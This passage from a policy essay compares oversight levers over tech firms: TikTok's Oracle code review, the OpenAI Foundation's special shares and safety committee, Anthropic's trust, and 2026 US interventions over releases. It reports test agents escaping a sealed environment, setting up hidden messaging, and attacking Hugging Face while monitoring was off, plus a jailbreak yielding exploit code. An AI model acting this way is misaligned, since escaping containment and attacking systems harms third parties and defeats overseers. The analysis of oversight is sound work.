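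Under the draft, Oracle would have had to finish its first review within 180 days. Simkins said that reviewers would scan most of the code automatically, compare any publicly available components with the originals, and read selected parts themselves. Later reviews would focus on changes to the code. Reviewers would also run the finished software in a secure environment to see how it behaved.

Oracle would have to review about 11 million lines a day to cover 2 billion in 180 days. Even over three years, the rate would be about 1.8 million a day, so both estimates presumably rely heavily on automation. They may also be for reviews of different thoroughness, in which case Oracle could have met the 180-day deadline without giving the government the assurance it wanted.

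Newman wrote that a perfect review would be impossible. Steven Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who also gave evidence for TikTok, replied that no review is perfect. Security specialists try to make an attack more trouble than it is worth, and he thought China had easier ways to get information about Americans, such as hacking or buying data from brokers.

That answers the fear about data well, but it answers the fear about videos less completely. A foreign government cannot easily buy hidden influence over what 170 million people watch, the way it can buy someone's location history.

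### What a code review would miss

Newman's other objection was that people could misuse a legitimate feature even if Oracle could check every line of code. TikTok employees could manually promote a video, a practice called heating, and viewers could not tell. The code would be the same whether they were promoting a singer or Chinese propaganda.

Newman thought officials would also have no reliable way to tell from the results why particular videos had become popular. If videos criticising an American ally became popular during a war, users might like them, TikTok's staff might consider them newsworthy, or the Chinese government might have asked for them.

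He saw a similar problem with data. The draft let ByteDance receive some information for engineering and business purposes. An auditor could see it leave the United States but could not follow what ByteDance did with it. Under Chinese law, the authorities could require the company to cooperate and to keep their request secret.

Newman contrasted this with a Chinese investment in a business near a military base. CFIUS could require a fence, a guard and a rule that no Chinese citizens may enter, then check the logbook against camera footage. At TikTok, permitted and forbidden activities could look the same from outside.

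Simkins replied that the draft would have created the missing records. Each promotion campaign would have an identification number and need approval from TikTok U.S. Data Security before Americans saw the videos. Oracle and the monitor would compare the campaigns with written policies. Most user data would stay in the United States, and the government would have to approve the rules for exceptions. This seems a fairly strong answer to the worry that someone in Beijing could promote a video unnoticed.

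The system that ranks videos was harder to check. It learns from what people watch, so the source code only partly determines what it recommends. Simkins said the code review was meant to stop anyone tampering with the system once it was in use, not necessarily to show how it made its decisions. The US unit would control the system's training in Oracle's data centres. Frontier AI models pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. Most of their behaviour comes from their weights, so an inspector learns little about it from the code that runs them.

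The two sides also disagreed about who would monitor compliance. Kevin Vorndran, then head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, said the bureau had no agents or analysts assigned to monitoring such agreements. Simkins answered that TikTok would pay the outside firms to do most of the monitoring. Vale had also paid the firm that certified its dam, but TikTok's monitors would have been more independent because the government had to approve them and they had a duty to report to it.

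Newman argued that the government would ultimately have had to trust ByteDance, and it did not. In December 2022 Forbes reported that ByteDance employees had improperly tracked journalists through their internet addresses. Staff had also sent American users' data to one another over an office messaging system with servers in China. TikTok's side pointed out that the agreement had never taken effect, so these incidents did not show that the agreement's safeguards would have failed. But they gave officials a reason to doubt that the company would follow the rules when no one was monitoring it.

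### The power to suspend TikTok

TikTok called the government's power to suspend the service a "kill switch", but Newman considered this "temporary stop" too narrow. The government could use it only for listed violations, such as blocking an inspection or putting unreviewed code into service, and not just because its intelligence agencies thought TikTok had become dangerous. TikTok could also contest each of the several steps in the procedure.

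Simkins pointed out that the government alone would decide whether a violation had occurred, and that a suspension would take effect within three days. Oracle could separately suspend the service if it found a problem in the code. He knew of no other CFIUS agreement that gave the government such a strong unilateral remedy.

Both descriptions seem fair. The power was strong, but the government could use it only after finding a violation on the list. If managers under pressure from Beijing promoted certain videos while following the written policies, the government might have had no grounds for a suspension.

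### Why the court accepted a forced sale

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok challenged the law as a violation of free speech and argued that its draft agreement would protect national security with less interference.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the law in December 2024 without deciding whether Newman or Simkins was right about the code. The judges treated the adequacy of Oracle's review as a question of judgment and deferred to the government on national security. They noted that the government had no specific intelligence that China had manipulated TikTok's content in the United States. The ruling is therefore good evidence of why officials rejected the agreement, but it does not establish that compliance was impossible to verify.

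Another reason the court preferred a sale was that TikTok's plan would have involved the government in the daily operations of a major communications platform, which could itself threaten free speech. AI developers might raise a similar objection to continuous oversight of models that produce text, although it would probably be weaker against checks on how they store their weights.

### The joint venture of January 2026

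The Supreme Court also upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed the ban. The sale closed on 22 January 2026, when a new joint venture took over responsibility for TikTok's US data, algorithm and content moderation. SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait, but TikTok US is finally a done* (2026) reports that ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, while Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX each took 15 per cent. According to a company memo described by Fortune (2025), affiliates of existing ByteDance investors were to hold another 30.1 per cent, and most of the seven directors would be American.

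Fortune (2026) identifies ownership as the main difference between the joint venture and TikTok's earlier plan. Many of the safeguards are similar. In its announcement on aggregoctt, the venture promised to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, keep it in Oracle's data centres, and review the source code continually with Oracle's help.

The sale did not make the software easier to inspect. If the code is still as long and changes as often as Newman described, Oracle has much the same job as before. Less now depends on that inspection, because the majority owners have less reason than ByteDance to hide something for the Chinese government.

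Oracle now inspects software for a business it partly owns, which makes its position more complicated. It would suffer if a security failure became public, but it would also lose money if it reported a problem that led to a suspension. Under the 2022 draft, a separate inspector would have checked its work.

The joint venture also kept some of TikTok's managers. Its chief executive, Adam Presser, and its chief security officer, Will Farrell, had both worked at TikTok and its US data unit, according to UAE Preferred. Presser had given evidence for TikTok in the lawsuit. Day-to-day compliance therefore depends partly on people who worked under the arrangement the government rejected.

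## The OpenAI Foundation: special shares and a committee that can stop a release

At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a nonprofit holds rights like those that governments hold in the earlier cases. The OpenAI Foundation has special shares that let it choose the directors of the business, and one of its committees can stop a model's release. The committee's chair has testified that the committee formally requested delays twice. But in July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into another company's servers. A veto over releases could not have prevented that, because nobody had proposed a release.

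### How the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned to move the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the business.

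The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's restructuring because OpenAI was a charity. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and California's supervises charitable assets held in that state. Both pressed OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in charge, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 they conditionally agreed not to object to a revised plan. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation controlled by the foundation.

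The foundation owned 26 per cent of OpenAI Group at that point, worth about $130 billion. New investors have since reduced its stake, perhaps to about 22 per cent by March 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring. A stake of that size would not normally let an owner pick the board, but the foundation can because it holds a separate class of shares.

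### The Class N shares

OpenAI set out the rights of these shares, called Class N common stock, in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). The foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. In addition, OpenAI Group needs the foundation's written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the mission in its charter
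- agree to a merger or similar deal, or sell material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares

Like an ordinary golden share, the list protects the company's ownership, its purpose and the veto itself. The right to appoint directors goes much further, giving the foundation a majority owner's control over who runs the business.

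That power would be slow and clumsy to use against a single model. If managers were about to release something dangerous, the foundation would have to dismiss OpenAI Group's directors, find new ones and rely on them to overrule the managers. Most of the foundation's own directors would also be dismissing themselves, because in September 2026 nine of the ten, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board.

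None of the six listed matters mentions training or releasing a model. The item on material assets might apply if OpenAI Group sold a leading model's weights outright. It would be harder to apply to a licence that gave another company a copy, because OpenAI Group would still have the model. Yandex's veto over intellectual property had much the same gap.

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner, so the foundation's special shares may soon be tested. Not For Private Gain found no amendments to OpenAI Group's charter between the restructuring and early September. Selling shares to the public need not weaken the foundation, provided the new shares carry no vote on directors. The foundation would normally have to approve any new shares with such a vote. It can also give up its Class N shares, and the right to appoint directors that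 comes with them, whenever its board chooses.

### What the committee can require

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee gets its authority from a board resolution and a contract, not from the shares. In a resolution of 15 September 2024, the nonprofit's board assigned the committee to oversee safety and security in "model development and deployment". After the restructuring, the committee belonged to the foundation but the models belonged to OpenAI Group, so OpenAI agreed to establish the committee's authority over the company by contract. Under the memorandum, this contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions relating to safety and security.

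The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release. Unlike most holders of a golden share, it can therefore tell the company what to fix.

The committee can also halt a release that meets the company's own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. The committee's power to be stricter matters when a model poses a danger that the framework does not cover.

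On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This makes the committee's demand harder to resist, because the directors could not properly reject it on the grounds that a delay would cost money. Not For Private Gain called this rule "a critical foundational requirement" in its November 2025 assessment, even though it opposed the restructuring as a whole.

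The weak point is the contract. OpenAI has not published it, so outsiders do not know which actions count as "relating to safety and security", how much notice the committee gets or what happens if it does not answer. A broad reading of that phrase would give the committee a say in how OpenAI trains and tests its models, while a narrow one might leave it with little beyond releases.

The contract could also be easy to change. The same nine people sit on both boards, so the two sides in a renegotiation would not have clearly different interests. The attorneys general asked for some protection against this, mainly in the form of notice.

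### What the attorneys general are told

The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a headquarters move out of California. The 21 days start only once the notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review a transaction and charge the foundation for reasonable costs.

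The rules for changing the committee are looser. The foundation must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not specify how many days. OpenAI must also promptly provide the contract and any material amendments to it. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

These rights give the two officials information but no veto. California's attorney general can also meet senior managers every quarter and members of a foundation committee twice a year. The state could go to court if OpenAI broke the agreement, and OpenAI cannot end it without the state's written consent.

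The memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell the attorney general about a forthcoming model. The attorney general would learn in advance if OpenAI planned to weaken the committee, but might not learn that the committee was about to approve a risky release.

### Four part-time members

The committee became independent of management in 2024, when Altman left it. The Decoder lists its members at the time as Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. All four were still directors of the foundation in September 2026.

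Kolter chairs the committee and is the only director of the foundation who does not sit on OpenAI Group's board. The attorneys general made this separation a condition. They also required the foundation to have a second such director within a year of the restructuring, but it had not named one by early September 2026. In July, the foundation appointed two new directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. D'Angelo has a similar tie, because Quora's chatbot service, Poe, is a major customer.

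Kolter may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety and security. But he depends on what managers choose to send to the board, as the directors of Vale and Volkswagen did.

The foundation could fill that gap with its own staff. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must provide the people, models and technology that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. In principle, the committee could borrow engineers to check what managers report.

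There is no public sign that it has done so. According to Not For Private Gain, the foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it has announced work on grants and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". The question was about safety research, so he may not have meant to play down the committee. Still, his answer suggests that the foundation relies heavily on the company it oversees.

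There is also some doubt about who inside OpenAI assesses the most serious risks. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 the company disbanded its preparedness team, which did this work. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Two formal requests for delay

In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models".

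Kolter added that the committee had asked for more information before its final review many other times, and that this had also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This is better evidence than exists for most golden shares, which governments rarely use. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony answers part of that criticism.

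In the published passage, though, Kolter did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted, and some of the delays may date from before the restructuring. A three-day delay to finish a test would matter much less than a three-month delay to fix a dangerous fault. Since OpenAI apparently agreed each time, it is also unclear from these requests what would happen if its managers refused. The committee is not publicly known to have stopped a release permanently.

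The informal delays may be the more useful part of the testimony. If the company waits for the committee's final review before releasing a model, every unanswered question delays the release, so managers have a reason to answer quickly and fully. This arrangement suits a release because it has a date and test results that outsiders can read beforehand.

Other decisions in 2026 are harder to trace to the committee. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputes this. Whichever side is right about the framework, the committee could have insisted on the safeguards, but its view of the release is not public.

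In August OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to the Preparedness Framework. The company also paused training for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). The committee may have been involved, but managers can slow a project without it. Outside pressure can also cause delays, as when OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

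### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident began in training and testing. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures, press reports and outside investigations. In May, models in training found a way to reach the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. From 12 May, agents working on separate tasks also exchanged messages on an improvised board. One of OpenAI's teams noticed but did not realise what it meant.

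On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate.

About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Over a weekend they took more than 17,000 actions, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

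Staff had several chances to stop, most obviously on 27 June and 7 July. Neither decision was about a release, so neither would normally go to a board committee. But the committee's remit includes the safety of model development, so unlike Vale's golden share, it probably did cover the conduct that went wrong. If Kolter had known in June that agents were getting out of their test environments, the committee could presumably have demanded a halt.

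OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures, but it did say the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. Requiring the committee's consent for every test would overwhelm its four members, who have other jobs. Requiring the company to report any escape from a test environment within a day would be more practical, but the committee would need staff who could judge the reports.

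### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job.

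In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni wrote separately that he believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

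OpenAI rejected that account the next day, saying an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. A developer has good reasons to control what information leaves the company, including the security of its models. Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared.

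The dispute matters for the committee even if OpenAI's account is correct. The researchers said communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If so, problems are less likely to reach METR or the directors. The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). So the committee heard directly from people below management, but only after they had lost their jobs.

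On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. This could give directors a source of information other than managers. But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and the pilot appears much more restrictive. OpenAI also sets up the programme itself, without the government approval of inspectors that TikTok had offered.

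### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also given special shares to a body without a financial stake in the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the terms Anthropic published in September 2023, the trust can elect and remove some of the directors, and over time a majority of them. It also receives notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. Those terms gave the trust no veto over particular models, so trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

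The trust is therefore closer to the OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares than to its committee. Its trustees look more independent than the foundation's directors, nearly all of whom also sit on the board they are supposed to oversee. But Anthropic's 2023 terms, which it may have revised since, let a large enough majority of its shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's investors cannot take away the Class N shares that way, because only the foundation can give them up.

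## The US government and AI releases in 2026: intervention without a share

In June 2026 the US government used an export control order to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 customers at the government's request. The government owned no golden share in either company. By 9 July the public could use both companies' new models. Officials acted within days, but they had no published standard for deciding which models were too dangerous, and neither company had a clear way to appeal.

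### A voluntary scheme

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for checking models with advanced hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models the scheme covered. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

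The order does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models. It also gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have required approval without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Ten days later, the Commerce Department relied on an existing export statute.

### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

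Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, access to either model. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available,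 but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same code, including some of its own older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

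The ban also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it affected internal deployment as well as sales. None of the golden shares in the earlier cases gave a government that power over internal deployment. But the ban restricted users by nationality, so American employees could have kept using the models inside the company for any purpose, however risky.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

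Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because a product might reach a foreign military intelligence service. The second provision concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet Lutnick applied it to all foreigners.

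It was also unclear what Anthropic had exported. The letter covered the models, not just their weights, and treated remote use as a transfer of the model. But remote users never receive the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill to extend the rules to remote access was still before Congress.

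The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might defend its position. A foreign company can train its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions, a technique called distillation, so access might give away much of what the weights contain. The essay argues that this is probably not enough, because the rules let companies share the machine-readable form of a program with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the department and found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

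The *Harvard Law Review* essay accepts that giving a foreigner the weights would probably count as a release of technology. The department would therefore have had a stronger case against transferring the weights than against the remote access it cut off.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court had less reason to decide who was right.

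### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick first relaxed the ban on 26 June. According to Reddie (2026), he told Anthropic that its safeguards were now good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use it again. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, but only for organisations on the government's list. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

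Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If CAISI considered the old safeguards extremely strong, it is harder to see why the government had to withdraw the model while Anthropic improved them.

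Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises apply to future models, so the government got more than a fix for Fable 5. It had bargained similarly before approving Nippon's purchase of U.S. Steel.

Enforcing the promises may be harder. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. But Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick did not define a breach, and did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. Another worldwide shutdown would also be an extreme response to something like a late report about a jailbreak.

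### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company thought it might have to release the model in stages, but did not expect the government to approve each customer. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release. A source told Axios for *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the offices asked because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

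On 24 June Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who had threatened to use the golden share at U.S. Steel nine months earlier. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* mentions reports that Lutnick more bluntly warned Altman not to release the model without prior approval. The next day Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Information.

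OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company sent customers' names to officials, who gave feedback. OpenAI presented this as voluntary, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The government may not have caused all of that delay, because OpenAI had expected some kind of staged release.

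CAISI tested the model during this period, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. In OpenAI's own tests, which give some idea of the concern, GPT-5.6 found bugs in the Firefox and Chromium browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Altman later said that the company had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026). He did not describe any of them, so it is hard to tell whether the delay made the model safer.

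A White House official denied that there had been any approval to give, telling Axios in a statement for *Scoop* (2026) that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. That accurately describes the executive order. But two weeks before its own launch, OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose two models in one evening. As at Granite City, officials apparently got what they wanted without formally using a legal power. The denial also made it hard for OpenAI to appeal, since the government said there had been no refusal.

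### The government as a customer

Government contracts gave officials another kind of leverage. Early in 2026, the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to both the department and defence contractors.

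In that dispute, the government was using its purchasing power to loosen a developer's restrictions. A few months later it banned Fable 5 because the safeguards seemed too weak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government's bad relationship with Anthropic made it hard for outsiders to tell whether it was worried about safety or trying to hurt a company it disliked.

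### Was speed worth the improvisation?

The main argument for the government's intervention is that it was fast. Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5's release, and the model was unavailable the same evening. Congress could not have passed a law in that time, and bills to create a permanent regulator were still pending in December. If the jailbreak had given criminals a powerful new way to attack hospitals or banks, a delay of even a few weeks might have allowed serious damage. The government could also reverse its decision once Anthropic had improved the safeguards.

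The ban worked quickly because Anthropic ran the models as a service and could switch them off. If the company had published the weights, the order could have stopped it from distributing more copies but could not have recalled those already abroad.

Much of the haste was avoidable, though. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government and others to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If officials had objected then, customers would not have suddenly lost a product they were already using. With GPT-5.6, officials raised their concerns before the public had access, and the disruption was much smaller.

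The government's handling of evidence is also difficult to defend. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the ban and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it came from the government's own risk assessment, and that CAISI was the body that did such work.

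Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives had already asked for that assessment. In their letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other available models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would have to do to get the ban lifted. Anthropic needed answers to much the same questions. The company supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process for using it.

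Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a similar criticism. Under a normal licensing system, applicants at least know what they must show and how to challenge a refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI had neither protection, nor the deadline and court review that the Belgian pipeline scheme offered.

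An emergency power probably has to let officials act before they have written a full explanation. That justifies a few days of secrecy, but not 18. Lutnick could still have suspended access on 12 June and given Anthropic written evidence the following week.

### The framework that stayed secret

Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta went to Washington on 4 August to review a draft of the voluntary scheme. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House would show it only to a select group of companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The scheme was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

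When a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, considers the scheme "voluntary" in name only.

The White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026). Those models may be less capable than the ones that worried officials in June. But a mistake about an open model would be harder to correct than the one the government thought Anthropic had made with Fable 5.

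A check before release also misses what happens during training and testing. OpenAI announced the public launch of GPT-5.6 late on 7 July, after the government had finished its tests. The same day, it resumed the internal hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Officials had been examining a model that OpenAI wanted to sell, and there is no public sign that they knew about the earlier trouble in the internal tests. Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had broken into other companies' systems three times, Forlini reported.

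### Stakes of 5 and 50 per cent

While officials were deciding what to do about GPT-5.6, OpenAI was discussing whether the government should own part of the company. In early July the *Financial Times* reported that Altman had proposed a 5 per cent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Altman wanted the other leading American developers to contribute the same share to a public fund, modelled on one that pays Alaskans an annual dividend from oil wealth. The talks were at an early stage, and Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies".

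Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a much more ambitious bill in June. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would give a public fund 50 per cent of the voting shares in US AI companies. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year.

A 5 per cent stake would give the government almost no formal power over a release. At OpenAI, even a much larger block of ordinary shares would not let it choose the directors, because the OpenAI Foundation holds that right through its Class N shares. The government would need special rights like those China obtained with its 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary, and the reported proposal did not mention any.

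Half the votes would give the fund far more power in a company with ordinary voting rules. The fund could block any resolution that needed a majority, and it could usually choose the directors, since some shareholders never vote. Those directors could order managers to delay a model or change how they train the next one, but they would depend on managers for information, as Volkswagen's supervisory board did. At OpenAI, the fund might own half the votes without controlling the board unless the bill also covered the Class N shares.

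### A shareholder that judges releases

A government with a stake could make money from a release that it ought to stop. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* raised this problem when the proposal became public. The conflict grows with the size of the stake. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, a government with a 5 per cent stake would lose about $430 million, which is small compared with the federal budget. Sanders's fund would lose $70 billion if all its holdings fell by 1 per cent.

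His dividend could also lead voters to press for model releases. Paying $1,000 to roughly 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, or nearly 5 per cent of the fund. A politician who wanted to hold back several models might have to explain why next year's payment would be smaller.

The objection has limits. Governments already collect more tax when companies do well, and they still regulate them. A public fund with shares in the whole industry would also lose value if a dangerous release caused a disaster and people stopped trusting AI. Altman's plan to include every leading developer would give officials less reason to favour one company. If OpenAI alone handed over shares, the government could profit from delaying a competitor's model.

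Keeping the investment away from the officials who judge safety would help more. In the summer of 2026, the same officials often handled both. Altman had raised the idea of a government stake with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he negotiated the release of GPT-5.6 with both. There is no evidence that the offer affected their decision, and Altman had first suggested a stake in early 2025, long before the delay. But an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like an attempt to gain favour with the administration.

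The government's shares in Intel rose by nearly 400 per cent in less than a year, which may make officials keener on such deals. But Intel does not need the government's permission to release products, and a stake in an AI developer would probably require an act of Congress.

A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel, which pays nothing and cannot be sold, would avoid the financial conflict. Neither Altman's proposal nor Sanders's bill took that form, because both were meant to give the public part of the profits from AI.

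## Nuclear power: approval of new owners alongside resident inspectors

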